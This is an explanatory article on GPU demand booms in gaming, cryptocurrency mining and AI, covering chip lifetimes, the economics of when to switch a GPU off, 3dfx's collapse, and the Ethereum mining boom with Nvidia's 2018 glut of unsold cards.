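# GPU booms in gaming, cryptocurrency mining and AI, and what became of the hardware

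## What graphics processors do, and when one stops being worth running

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. It took its modern form in the 1990s, when computers needed a way to draw three-dimensional scenes without tying up the main processor, the CPU. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the GPUs that people buy separately from a computer. The valuation firm Kroll, in *Valuing AI Servers* (2026), put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80% to 90%.

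People have bought GPUs in bulk to play video games, mine cryptocurrency and, most recently, build and run AI models. Demand from games and mining outran supply more than once and then dropped, leaving chip makers with unsold stock and owners with machines they no longer wanted. The sums in AI are much larger. Nvidia's data-centre sales had passed $115 billion a year by December 2025, according to *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a note from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. What those machines will be worth in five years depends partly on how the chips work and partly on a simple rule for when to switch one off.

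### One chip, three uses

A common screen has about two million pixels, and a game redraws all of them sixty or more times a second. The colour of one pixel depends very little on the colour of the next, so a graphics processor, which has thousands of small calculating units, can work on thousands of pixels at once. A CPU has a few fast, flexible cores and works on far fewer pixels at a time.

Cryptocurrency mining is a similar kind of work. Some cryptocurrencies pay newly issued coins to whoever first solves a puzzle, an arrangement called proof-of-work. The miner's computer takes a batch of recent transactions, adds a trial number and runs both through a scrambling function called a hash. If the result falls below a target, the miner wins the coins. Otherwise the computer tries another number. No attempt depends on any other, so a GPU can make millions of them side by side. Miners call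 the number of attempts per second the hashrate. For some coins, including Bitcoin, engineers have designed single-purpose chips, called ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), that can compute only that coin's puzzle.

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and running it means multiplying big tables of them together, layer after layer. Each entry in the resulting table is a separate small calculation, so the work is again easy to split up. Training (building a model) and inference (running the finished model to answer requests) both consist mostly of this arithmetic.

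AI chips usually have to exchange more data than mining chips. A mining card can work alone for months with a slow internet connection, but a large AI model often does not fit in one GPU's memory. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) had to spread a language model with 70 billion parameters over as many as 80 Nvidia V100s, an older data-centre GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory. Each GPU computed a layer or so and passed its result to the next. AI hardware therefore depends heavily on memory and fast connections, which makes it awkward to reuse.

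### A card in a PC and a rack in a data centre

Gamers buy a GPU on a graphics card, a board that plugs into an ordinary PC and has its own fans and a socket for the monitor. Anyone with a PC and a large enough power supply can use a second-hand card right away, so miners can sell theirs to gamers.

Most of the GPUs that AI companies buy sit on special boards inside servers, with fast links between them. Nvidia's main generations of these chips are the V100, the A100, the H100 and its close relative the H200, Blackwell (B200, B300 and GB300) and Rubin. Cao and colleagues bought 128 retired V100s and also had to find the boards, servers to hold them, and high-speed network cards and switches. By March 2026 the V100s sold for about $60 each, or $7,680 for all 128, which was roughly a third of the working cluster's total cost of about $22,000.

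Newer equipment is harder still to take apart. Nvidia's NVL72 is a rack that arrives as one machine with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. It takes up less than a square metre and costs about $3 million, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). It draws about 120 kilowatts, against 5 to 10 for a normal server rack, according to Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips*. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so the building needs liquid cooling. Kroll contrasts these racks with a traditional server, which costs around $10,000 and which an owner could sell or strip for parts. Owners rarely move a rack once it is in place, mainly because of power, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *The Second Contract* (2026).

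### Four lifetimes

"How long does a GPU last?" has at least four answers, and arguments about AI spending often go wrong because people mix them up.

Physical life is the time until the chip or its board breaks. The longest good record comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers 19,319 of its GPUs, all installed before 2016, of which 15,099 never showed either of the two main faults. That 78% probably overstates the GPUs' reliability. More than 30,000 GPUs passed through Titan's roughly 19,000 positions, so the operators must have removed thousands before they had a chance to fail. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* also traces many of the failures to an unusual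 cause, corrosion in a resistor on the board. Failures were more common among GPUs far from the cool air and among those with heavier workloads.

Later generations have done better, though under lighter use. For *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), Cui, Patke and colleagues tracked Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs, for 855 days. Errors were frequent, but staff typically cleared them with a reset or a reboot, and a typical server was available 99.5% of the time. Six cards among 448 A100s and 608 H100s were replaced, according to Zeoli's *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026). However, Delta's A100s were busy only about half the time, and its H100s much less. Heavier use does not seem to make much difference. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) describes GPUs at Jean Zay, a French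 supercomputer, working intensively for five to six years and then moving to lighter jobs for several more. These findings are hard to reconcile with the popular figure of one to three years, which Sayers repeats in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* (2026).

A company chooses the accounting life of its machines. It spreads the cost of a machine over the years it expects to use it, and calls each year's share depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. The longer life raises reported profit with no change in the business. Hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, mostly use five or six years. The assumed life also affects estimates of what AI computing costs. In a model by the research group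 Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt US data centre costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years, and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

How long a chip is worth running also depends on how soon the next generation appears. *CEO-DC* (2025) dates the V100 to 2017, the A100 to 2020, the H100 to 2023 and the B200 to 2024. Cao and colleagues put the usual gap at about two years, while Princeton CITP puts it at 12 to 18 months. Each new generation does more work per watt, so customers will pay less for an hour on the old chips, even though those chips are physically unchanged. Kroll expects this kind of obsolescence to reduce the value of AI servers more than wear does.

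A GPU's economic life ends when its rent, the price of using it for one hour, no longer covers its running cost. Running cost is what the owner pays per hour to keep an installed GPU working, chiefly for power, cooling, space and staff, excluding the purchase price. Some writers use the term "economic life" more strictly. Fortune (2026) reported the view of Brightman, a critic of the industry's accounts, that a chip's economic life is over once its revenue fails to cover purchase cost and the cost of capital as well as operating expense. By this test he gets about three years for AI hardware. The stricter test is reasonable for judging whether a GPU was worth buying, but an owner who already has one is deciding whether to keep running it.

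### The shutdown rule

Once an owner has bought a GPU, the purchase price is spent whether or not the GPU runs. The owner should therefore keep it running as long as it earns more in rent than it costs to run, even if it never earns back its purchase price.

Suppose a company buys a GPU for $30,000, rents it out for 8,000 hours a year, and pays $0.40 an hour to run it. The rent it can charge falls every year.

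| Year | Rent per hour | Running cost per hour | Cash left over that year | Purchase price not yet recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $0.40 | $12,800 | $17,200 |
| 2 | $1.40 | $0.40 | $8,000 | $9,200 |
| 3 | $0.90 | $0.40 | $4,000 | $5,200 |
| 4 | $0.60 | $0.40 | $1,600 | $3,600 |
| 5 | $0.35 | $0.40 | –$400 | $4,000 |

The company should switch the GPU off at the end of year 4. By then it has lost $3,600 before interest, so the purchase was a mistake, but stopping earlier or continuing into year 5 would have made the loss bigger. Suppose the company depreciates the GPU over five years, at $6,000 a year. Its accounts show a loss on the GPU from year 3, and Brightman's test would retire it then, even though it goes on bringing in cash through year 4. When the company switches it off, $6,000 of its cost is still on the books, and the company has to write that down by charging it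 against profit all at once.

In September 2026, six years after its launch, the A100 rented for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, well above what it cost to run. Zeoli estimated the running cost at about $0.40 an hour, of which power was only $0.05 and data centre space most of the rest.

Running a GPU costs little compared with buying one, so a GPU can earn far too little to recover its purchase price and still be worth running. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) calculates the electricity cost per hour by multiplying the GPU's power draw in kilowatts by the price per kilowatt-hour and a factor for cooling and other building overhead. For one GPU's share of an NVL72 rack at full load, Epoch AI's figures of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and an overhead factor of 1.14 give about 16 cents an hour. The same share of the rack's $3 million price, spread over five years of continuous use, is about 95 cents an hour,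 or six times as much. Foxconn, which builds AI servers, has given the same ratio of hardware depreciation to electricity cost for a data centre full of Rubin racks, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

One complication is that the rule should count only costs that stop when the machine stops. An owner who has built the hall, or signed a long lease on it, pays for the space either way, so may rationally rent out the machine for less than its full running cost.

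Another is resale value, what a used machine sells for. Suppose a second company can run the GPU in the table for $0.20 an hour because it has cheap power and space. At the end of year 3 it could still expect to make $3,200 in year 4 and $1,200 in year 5, so it might pay up to $4,400 for the GPU, while the first owner would make only $1,600 by keeping it. (The full valuation formula does the same sum with interest and risk added.) The sale would leave the market with as many GPUs as before. How much cheap power can extend a GPU's useful life depends on the job. Cao and colleagues compared their V100s with used H100s, counting purchase and electricity over three years. On a small model with 8 billion parameters, the V100s were cheaper at all four electricity prices they tried. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the V100s cost more at all four: $0.12 against $0.08 per million tokens (the word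 fragments that models process) at Chinese prices, and $0.33 against $0.09 at Brazilian ones.

The last complication is scarce power. Princeton CITP points out that if a data centre has no electricity to spare, an old GPU takes the place of a newer one that could earn several times as much. The owner may then retire it while its rent still exceeds its running cost. This argument leaves out the new GPU's purchase price, which counts because the owner has not yet paid it. In year 4 of the example, the old GPU clears $0.20 an hour. If a new one would clear $2.00 before its purchase cost, and that cost works out at $1.20 an hour, it still leaves $0.80, so the owner should swap. If Nvidia has no new GPUs to deliver, the owner should keep the old one.

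A buyer doesn't know in advance when a GPU will stop being worth running, because rents can rise, and each rise lengthens the economic life of GPUs already in place. One-year contracts for an H100 went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to the index in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

The same rule applies to miners, except that they earn coins instead of rent. A card's income depends on the coin's price, the reward and the card's share of the total hashrate. Companies such as Meta that use their own chips have no rental income to go by, so they have to judge what the chip adds to their business, which Rajgopal calls value in use. Gamers earn no income from a card and stop using it when new games run badly.

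When prices fall, owners keep using their machines until prices drop to the running cost, which is lower than the price at which new purchases stop paying. In any boom, a glut can therefore last long after buying has stopped.

### Five questions to ask of a boom

1. Who buys the chips, and what do they earn from them? A gamer spends out of wages. A miner earns coins whose price may halve in a month. A neocloud, a younger company such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out GPUs, earns rent under contracts that may run for years or may not.

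2. How quickly does supply respond? Nvidia and AMD do not own factories and must order chips months ahead. Orders they place at the height of a shortage can arrive after it has ended, and the used machines may come on sale at the same moment. AI equipment has to wait for buildings and power connections too.

3. Can the seller see the true demand? Chip makers sell most graphics cards through distributors and shops, and a card in a warehouse counts as sold. The trade calls cards that no end user has yet bought channel inventory. A seller may also not know whether a gamer or a miner took the card home. Dates in company accounts can mislead here as well: Nvidia closes its fiscal year in late January, so its fiscal 2019 is mostly calendar 2018.

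4. What ends the boom? It might be a fall in the price of a coin, a new generation of chips, supply catching up or lenders losing patience. It might also be a single decision. On 15 September 2022 the developers and operators of Ethereum, the cryptocurrency that most GPU miners worked on, moved it off proof-of-work in a change known as the Merge.

5. Who else can use the machines? This decides whether they become stranded hardware, working equipment whose intended use has gone or no longer pays back its cost. A graphics card has millions of possible second owners. A mining ASIC has none outside mining. Data-centre GPUs can do many kinds of computing, but Princeton CITP notes that a buyer needs power, cooling, networking and expertise, and that the companies with all four are largely the ones that would be selling. The custom AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves may be worse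 placed still. Kroll doubts that Google would hand a buyer the private code needed to run its chips, and suggests it might simply destroy them.

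## Gaming demand and the first mining rush, to 2016

Until about 2010, nearly everyone who bought a fast graphics card wanted it for games or professional work such as design. Players buy in waves, which shaped the industry that miners later bought from.

### Why players replace their cards

A graphics card usually becomes too slow before it breaks, because each year's big games need more calculations per frame. In the early 2010s, a card costing about $300 typically served for three years, according to TechPowerUp's *Why the Litecoin Craze Hurts More Than Helps Brand AMD Radeon* (2014). Owners short of money can easily put off a replacement for a year by turning down the picture quality.

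New chips bring purchases forward. AMD and Nvidia both released new generations between May and August 2016, and *Discrete Desktop GPU Market Trends Q3 2016* (Shilov, 2016) estimates that card shipments rose 38% from the second quarter to the third, to about 13 million. Some of that rise was seasonal, since shops stock up for the holidays, and the count includes cards that distributors and shops had not yet sold. New games can have the same effect. In 2015 neither company launched a remarkable card, yet shipments of the most expensive models doubled from 2.9 million to 5.9 million. In *High-end add-in boards shipments increased in 2015, while all else declined*, Dow attributes the increase to that year's games.

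The old card then goes to a player with less money or simpler tastes, because a card that struggles with the newest games can still run last year's games, or the newest ones at lower quality. If the first owner sells the old card for $100, a $300 replacement costs $200 net. But every used card on sale competes with chip makers' cheaper new ones. Miners later sold their cards into this same market.

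### The 3D boom of the 1990s and the end of 3dfx

In the early 1990s most PCs had graphics hardware that drew only flat images. 3dfx Interactive, a Californian company founded in 1994, designed chips that drew three-dimensional scenes. It began shipping the first, Voodoo Graphics, in September 1996, according to 3dfx's *Form 10-K/A*, an amended annual report. Other companies built the chips into cards, which they sold to players. 3dfx's revenue rose from $6.4 million in 1996 to $44.1 million in 1997 and $202.6 million in 1998, according to its *Form 10-K* (2001).

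Most of these customers were buying their first 3D card. At the start of 1999, 3D chips already made up almost all sales of PC graphics chips, according to Glaskowsky's *PC 3D Prepares for PlayStation* (2000). Sales still grew that year, but makers now depended on customers replacing their cards. There were many makers, and five of them (ATI, Nvidia, S3, Matrox and 3dfx) shared about two-thirds of the market.

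To sell finished cards itself, 3dfx bought the card maker STB Systems in May 1999 for $139.3 million. 3dfx's two largest customers, Creative and Diamond, had accounted for 58% of its revenue in 1998, but they competed directly with STB and stopped buying. Revenue still rose to $360.5 million in the year to January 2000, because a finished card sells for more than the chips on it, but gross profit fell from $83.0 million to $72.7 million.

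The next models, the Voodoo 4 and 5, came late. 3dfx's revenue for the quarter ending in July 2000 was $67 million, down 36% from a year earlier, according to CNNfn's *Supply crunch stings 3dfx* (2000). The chief executive, Alex Leupp, blamed a shortage of components. The Register (2000) also blamed the late models and 3dfx's price cuts on older Voodoo cards, and noted that a price war was hurting ATI too.

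By the autumn 3dfx had too many cards instead of too few. It had to give TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its chips, a forecast of its needs six months ahead, so it could not adjust quickly when shops cut their orders. The market price of its remaining stock dropped sharply, and it took charges of $10.3 million for excess inventory. The unsold cards were only one cause of the company's failure. Its net loss for the year to January 2001 was $340.5 million, including about $183 million in write-offs on companies it had bought.

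On 15 December 2000, 3dfx's board agreed to sell the company's core graphics business to Nvidia for $70 million in cash and up to a million Nvidia shares, and to wind up the rest. Nvidia received 3dfx's inventory but had not decided what to do with it, according to *3Dfx Fall Good Voodoo for NVidia* (2000). Players were still buying the cards, and five Voodoo models were among the ten best-selling graphics boards. Support for them ended in February 2001 and Nvidia declined to take it over, so owners came to rely on volunteers for drivers, the software that lets a PC use the card. Most players moved to Nvidia or ATI, which AMD bought in 2006.

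### A long decline in the number of cards

Jon Peddie Research, an American analyst firm, has counted graphics card shipments every quarter since 1987. Its totals include cards for offices, workstations and mining as well as games.

| Year | Cards shipped (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1998 or 1999 (the peak) | 114 to 116 |
| 2013 | 65 |
| 2014 | 50 |
| 2015 | 44 |
| 2020 | 42 |
| 2021 | over 50 |
| 2025 | 44 |

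The firm has given different figures for the peak. Dow gives 114 million cards in 1999, and GfxSpeak's *Add-in board market reaches $51.8 billion in 2021*, a later release, gives 116 million in 1998. Dow also gives 44 million cards for 2014 and 50 million for 2015, while De Maesschalck (2016), in *AMD gained marketshare from NVIDIA in Q4 2015*, reported the same release with those two figures swapped. De Maesschalck must be right, because the quarterly figures for 2015 add up to 44 million. By Shilov's count, makers shipped 32.65 million cards in the first three quarters, including 11.97 million in the third, and Dow's 4.9% fall in the fourth quarter implies another 11.4 million. The 2025 figure is the sum of four quarterly counts, the last of which comes from Jon Peddie Research's *PC Graphics Add-In Board Shipments Drop to 11M in Q4 2025* (2026).

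Most of the decline in card sales came from buyers who had never needed a fast card. In the late 1990s most PCs needed a separate graphics chip just to run a monitor well. Makers then built basic graphics into other chips in the PC, a change that 3dfx's chief technology officer, Scott Sellers, was already describing in 2000. The ratio of cards sold to desktop PCs sold fell from 63% in early 2008 to 37% at the end of 2015. Gamers kept buying cards, so total sales have been roughly flat since 2015, apart from a surge during the pandemic.

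### The 2008 recession

When players all put off buying at once, Nvidia's revenue fell 60% from a year earlier, to $481.1 million in the quarter ending 25 January 2009, and the company lost $147.7 million. Its chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang, told analysts that "November fell off a cliff" (Smalley, 2009, *Nvidia revenue plunges 60% in fourth quarter*).

Card shipments across the industry fell less, by 46% between the last quarters of 2007 and 2008, according to TechSpot's *Desktop graphics card sales reach lowest point since 2005*. Even that drop is measured from a high point, because Nvidia launched a very popular card, the 8800 GT, in late 2007. Laptops help to explain the gap, as Nvidia's revenue from laptop chips fell 63% from one quarter to the next, against 34% for desktop chips, Sramana Mitra reported. Distributors and PC makers probably made the drop worse by using up their stock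 before ordering more, which makes a chip maker's sales fall further than its customers' do.

The recovery took about a year. In the quarter ending January 2010, Nvidia's revenue was $983 million, more than double the figure a year earlier, and its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips) had recovered from 29.4% to 44.7%. By then the company could not make enough chips, according to its results statement on TechPowerUp. Some of the shortage arose because TSMC, which made Nvidia's chips as well as 3dfx's, had been having trouble with a new manufacturing process.

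Price cuts and time cleared the surpluses of 2000 and 2008. 3dfx disappeared and Nvidia had a bad year, but players still had PCs and wanted to play new games. A player who skips an upgrade in a recession has a card that is even further behind the next year, and so has more reason to buy.

### Bitcoin moves to GPUs, then leaves them

Bitcoin started in January 2009, and its first users mined it on ordinary CPUs. Its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, saw that faster hardware would concentrate mining among fewer people, and in December 2009 proposed "a gentleman's agreement to postpone the GPU arms race", as quoted in Great Wall of Numbers' *Visualizing sidechains and tabulating the aggregate losses of UTXOs (bitcoins)* (2014).

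According to Colwell, the programmer Laszlo Hanyecz posted a graphics-card mining program on a Bitcoin forum on 10 May 2010. Colwell estimates that a good GPU was 50 to 100 times faster than a CPU. Histories usually date GPU mining to October 2010, when a bitcoin cost about 10 cents, as CoinDesk (2020) does. The method probably spread that month, since The Next Web (2018) dates the first public release of GPU mining code to October, apparently overlooking Hanyecz's program.

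Miners had reason to run their cards harder than players do. An error in a game can show up as a glitch or a crash, but an error in mining only wastes one attempt out of millions. The University of New Mexico lecture *Bitcoin Mining* gives the example of a card that runs 50% faster than its rated speed and gets 30% of its results wrong, yet still produces 5% more correct attempts than it would at its rated speed (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05). The lecture also lists poor cooling among the drawbacks of mining on GPUs. A later buyer of such a card therefore had reason to ask how the miner had treated it.

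GPUs remained competitive for mining Bitcoin for about three years. Some miners moved to FPGAs (chips that the owner can reconfigure for one task), mostly to save electricity. ASICs, chips built for a single task, followed. The first, from a company called Avalon, appeared in early 2013 with 60 times the computing power of a $2,000 FPGA machine launched weeks before, and it cost less, according to Gizmodo. Taylor (2013), in *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon*, put the new chips orders of magnitude ahead of anything from Nvidia or AMD.

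A GPU earns less when faster machines join the network, because Bitcoin pays out a fixed number of coins per day, about 3,600 in 2013, however many machines compete for them. A card with one hundred-thousandth of the network's hashrate earns 0.036 bitcoins a day, or $3.60 at $100 a coin. If it draws 250 watts and power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs $0.60 a day, leaving $3. If other miners add enough ASICs to raise the total hashrate tenfold, the card's income drops to $0.36, less than the cost of its electricity. Only a higher coin price could make it profitable again, and that would also attract more ASICs.

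### Litecoin and the run on AMD cards

Graphics cards could still mine Litecoin, which the programmer Charles Lee launched in 2011. It works much like Bitcoin, but its mining puzzle needs a lot of memory. Its developers chose the puzzle to keep specialised chips out, according to CoinDesk's *Radeon GPUs in Demand as Litecoin Mining Difficulty Increases*. Graphics cards have plenty of fast memory, and AMD's were much better at mining Litecoin than Nvidia's.

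When cryptocurrency prices soared in late 2013, miners bought up the AMD cards in shops. AMD had launched its best model, the R9 290X, in October at $549. According to PC Perspective (2013), the cheapest on Amazon in December cost $725, while all but one of Nvidia's cards sold at about their normal prices, and the exception was only slightly more expensive. This is good evidence that miners caused the rise, since a general shortage would have affected both makers. By February 2014 the lowest price at the retailer Newegg was $900, or 64% over list, according to PC Perspective (2014). Other shops still had it for $700 to $740, according to Digital Trends' *AMD says recent graphics card shortage, price hikes*. The next model down, the R9 290, went from $399 to about $600.

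It is less clear who got the extra money. PC Perspective thought retailers kept it. However, AMD and its partners raised the price of the R9 290X to $699 in mid-February, according to TechRadar's *Radeon R290X sells out despite price hike, Litecoin mining to blame*, so AMD probably got a share by the end.

The rush ended within months. Litecoin's price fell during 2014, and chip makers found a way around the memory requirement and began selling Litecoin ASICs. Unlike the players of 2008, these miners had no reason to buy newer cards later, but they could sell their old ones to players.

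Their resale prices are hard to establish because there seems to be no systematic record of used prices from that year. Shipments of new cards fell 17.5% in the second quarter of 2014, compared with 5.5% in the same quarter of 2013, according to TechPowerUp (2014). Used mining cards probably account for some of this drop, although fewer desktop PCs were being sold with graphics cards anyway.

AMD came out of the first mining rush worse than Nvidia. For several years it had shipped around 35% of desktop graphics cards, but by mid-2015 its share was 18%, its lowest ever, according to KitGuru. A TechPowerUp editorial had predicted on 1 January 2014 that the mining craze would hurt AMD's brand. Damage to the brand may explain part of the drop, but Nvidia also released a strong new generation of cards in September 2014, and the two effects are difficult to separate. AMD's share was back to 29%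 by the third quarter of 2016, after it had released new cards. By then some miners were buying graphics cards again to mine Ethereum.

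## The 2017 mining boom and Nvidia's unsold cards in 2018

Ethereum launched in July 2015. The price of its currency, ether, rose from less than $10 on 1 January 2017 to nearly $800 a year later, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2022 order *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation*. Miners bought millions of graphics cards as the price rose. By the autumn of 2018 they had largely stopped, and Nvidia's distributors and shops had about three months' supply of unsold mid-range cards.

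### Why Ethereum suited graphics cards

Like Litecoin's developers, Ethereum's chose a puzzle that needs a lot of memory to make mining harder for cheap ASICs, as Peddie explains in *Nvidia's woes crypto giveth and taketh away*. The puzzle, ethash, involves reading from a table of data that had grown to more than two gigabytes by late 2017. For each attempt, the card scrambles a trial number to get a position in the table. It reads 128 bytes there and mixes them in to get the next position. It does this 64 times before checking whether the final result wins. The card cannot fetch the bytes in advance because each position depends on the previous read.

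Each attempt therefore requires reading 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes from memory and very little calculation, so memory speed determines the hashrate. The memory on AMD's RX 580, a mid-range card from 2017, can supply 256 billion bytes a second, enough for 31 million attempts. Berengueres (2018), in *Valuation of Crypto-Currency Mining Operations*, gave a working figure of 27 million, rising to 32 million for cards run above their rated speed.

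An ASIC designer could fit far more calculating circuits on a chip, but would still have to buy the same kind of memory that AMD and Nvidia were using. Bitmain, a Chinese maker of mining machines, did not start selling an Ethereum ASIC until April 2018. This time Nvidia's cards could compete with AMD's. The memory on Nvidia's GTX 1060, from the Pascal generation of 2016, was fast enough for about 23 million mining attempts a second.

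### What one card earned

A short formula gives a miner's daily income from one card:

daily income = (card's hashrate ÷ network's hashrate) × coins issued per day × price of a coin

Around 1 January 2018, an RX 580 mining Ethereum earned about $2.04 a day after electricity. The card made 27 million attempts a second, about one 5.6-millionth of the roughly 150 trillion made by all Ethereum miners together. Ethereum paid miners 3 ether for each block (a batch of transactions), and a new block came about every 15 seconds, which makes 17,280 ether a day. The card's share was 0.0031 ether, or $2.49 at $800 a coin. It had a power rating of 185 watts, so it used at most 4.4 kilowatt-hours a day, which cost $0.44 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

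Berengueres priced a rig of eight such cards at $6,756, including about $4,000 for the cards, or $500 each. If nothing changed, a card would pay for itself in eight months at $2.04 a day, or in nearly fourteen counting its share of the rig's other parts. Fees would add to that time, and Berengueres allowed 10% for software, hosting and membership of a pool, a group of miners who share their winnings so that each gets a steady income.

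### Why each new card lowers the others' income

As with Bitcoin, adding machines did not increase the daily payout, which was worth about $13.8 million. When blocks arrived too quickly, Ethereum's software made the puzzle harder until they slowed down.

Suppose miners plug in another million RX 580s. The network's hashrate rises by 18%, and the daily income of every card already running drops from $2.49 to $2.11. The new cards earn about $2.1 million a day between them, all of it at the expense of miners who were there before. (AI companies do not compete for a fixed sum in this way, because customers can spend more on AI in total.)

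Miners therefore had the most reason to buy cards while the price of ether was rising faster than the hashrate. Once enough new cards had joined the network, the payback time grew too long to justify buying more, so sales to miners could stop even if ether stayed at $800 and every installed card was still making money.

### How long miners expected a card to last

Berengueres valued rigs in coins instead of dollars, because a miner who spends $6,756 on a rig could have bought ether instead. A rig's value was the total number of coins it would ever mine minus its running costs, converted to coins at the price on the day of purchase. The estimate of output assumes that the network's hashrate grows 0.45% a day, a pace Bitcoin's network had sometimes reached. At that rate, a card's daily output of coins halves about every five months and falls to an eleventh of its initial level after 18 months.

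Here is what that growth rate would do to the RX 580 in the example, with ether staying at $800:

| Price of electricity | Power cost per day | Months until power costs more than the card earns | Total profit by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents per kWh | $0.22 | 18 | $386 |
| 10 cents per kWh | $0.44 | 13 | $286 |
| 19 euro cents per kWh (Amsterdam) | about $1.00 | 7 | $129 |

The card does not earn back its $500 in any of these cases. Berengueres found a similar result for a rig in Amsterdam. Measured in ether, the rig never recovered its cost, and its owner ended up with less than half the coins they would have had by buying ether outright.

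Berengueres estimated that a card would be useful for mining for 18 months and recommended treating it as a consumable. The estimate helps show how miners were thinking at the top of the boom, but it is a weak measurement because it relies on a fast growth rate taken from another coin. The supporting example is also doubtful. Berengueres claimed that the GTX 1060 was already almost worthless for mining, but used a hashrate of 10 million hashes a second, less than half of what the card's memory allows.

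The paper better explains why miners were in a hurry. A mining machine earns most in its first weeks, before other miners add theirs. Berengueres calculated that a $2,800 ASIC for mining another coin, Bitcoin Cash, would earn 57% fewer coins over its lifetime if it arrived 140 days late. A miner could therefore sensibly pay well over list price for a card that was in stock.

### How many cards miners bought

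Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners bought more than three million graphics cards in 2017, worth $776 million, according to CGW's *JPR on Q4 2017 Add-In Board Market* (2018). That is about $260 a card. The firm thought AMD had gained the most from these sales.

Three million cards is probably too low. Ethereum's network was making 150 trillion attempts a second, which would take 5.6 million cards at 27 million attempts each, and nearly all of that hashrate had been added since the start of 2017. Gamers already owned some of those cards, but miners were also using cards to mine other coins.

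The firm expected miners to buy fewer cards in 2018 because expensive cards and electricity were cutting into their profits, but it did not expect card prices to fall soon, according to Digital Trends' *Digital coin miners purchased more than 3 million graphics cards in 2017*. It suggested that gamers could offset the high prices by mining when they were not playing. Its next quarterly report described mining's influence as waning. TechPowerUp reported that shipments of all graphics processors, including the basic ones built into other chips, had fallen 10% from the previous quarter, although sales usually dip after the holidays.

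### The glut, quarter by quarter

Ether peaked at over $1,400 in January 2018, according to the appeals judges Fletcher and Sanchez (2023) in *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp*, the investors' lawsuit over these events. It fell for most of the year and had lost more than 90% of its value by December. At $100 a coin and with the hashrate unchanged, the RX 580 in the example would have earned 31 cents a day, less than its electricity cost.

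Meanwhile, Nvidia was trying to get more cards into shops. NVIDIA (2024) later told the Supreme Court that retailers' stocks were unusually low in February 2018 and that some gamers could not find or afford a card. The company's gaming revenue for the quarter was $1.723 billion, 68% more than a year earlier. But it had to order wafers (the silicon discs that chips are made on) from TSMC and memory from Samsung well in advance, and according to Peddie, the mining market dried up between the order and the delivery.

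Nvidia's total revenue from May to July 2018 was $3.12 billion, slightly below the $3.21 billion of the previous quarter. Revenue can stay close to level while unsold cards build up at distributors and retailers. On 16 August, Nvidia cut its revenue forecast for the next quarter by 2.2%.

On 15 November, Nvidia reported revenue of $3.18 billion for August to October, about 2% less than it had forecast but 21% more than a year earlier, according to PC Gamer's *Crypto-mining crash leaves Nvidia with 'excess' inventory of Pascal cards*. It took a $57 million charge for older components and chips that it no longer expected to sell at full value. Distributors and shops held more than 12 weeks' supply of mid-range Pascal cards, which Nvidia expected to take one or two quarters to clear, according to Takahashi, in *Nvidia CEO*. At the usual rate of sales, that stock could have lasted nearly all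 of the next quarter without new orders for mid-range chips.

Nvidia held back shipments to let inventory run down, and forecast revenue of $2.70 billion for the following quarter. Analysts had expected $3.40 billion (Kelleher, 2018, *Nvidia's Stock Plunges as Much as 19%*). Nvidia's shares fell 28.5% in two trading days, from $202.39 to $144.70.

Nvidia's revenue from November 2018 to January 2019 was $2.21 billion, 18% below its November forecast and about 30% less than in the previous quarter. Besides mining, Nvidia blamed a weak economy, particularly in China, and disappointing sales of its new high-end cards.

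The $57 million charge was small compared with the lost sales. Nvidia's customers owned most of the surplus cards, so the glut hurt the company mainly by reducing its shipments.

### Why lower prices did not bring buyers back

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had expected gamers to buy the surplus as prices came down. He told analysts "We were as surprised as anyone else," and said that prices had fallen more slowly than he expected and the extra sales had also taken longer to arrive.

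Gamers would have had to buy many more cards to make up for the sales lost when miners stopped buying. If miners had been buying one card in five, gamers would have had to buy 25% more cards to keep unit sales level. If the price also fell by 20%, they would have had to buy 56% more to keep revenue level. Few gamers replace a working card just because a new one has become somewhat cheaper.

Some people who wanted a card had good reason to wait. Shops were slow to cut prices on cards they had bought during the shortage, and buyers often hold off while prices are falling. Nvidia also launched its next generation, the RTX cards, in September 2018. PC Gamer suggested that people had put off buying in anticipation of them, which would have hurt sales of the older Pascal cards still in warehouses.

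Miners were also selling their used cards. The GTX 1060 and similar models had been popular with them, so these cards competed directly with the new ones that Nvidia most needed to clear. According to Berengueres, many mining farms had preferred ordinary gaming cards, which came with a two-year warranty, to mining-only cards, which had none. Some of the used cards may therefore still have been under warranty.

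Nobody seems to have counted how many used cards miners sold in 2018. If they sold 25% of the 5.6 million cards estimated from Ethereum's hashrate, that would be 1.4 million, about a tenth of what the industry normally ships in three months. That is too few to explain the whole glut, but enough to matter in one price range. Miners with cheap electricity could keep their cards running longer, so the used cards probably reached the market gradually and held down sales of new cards for longer.

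### What Nvidia could see

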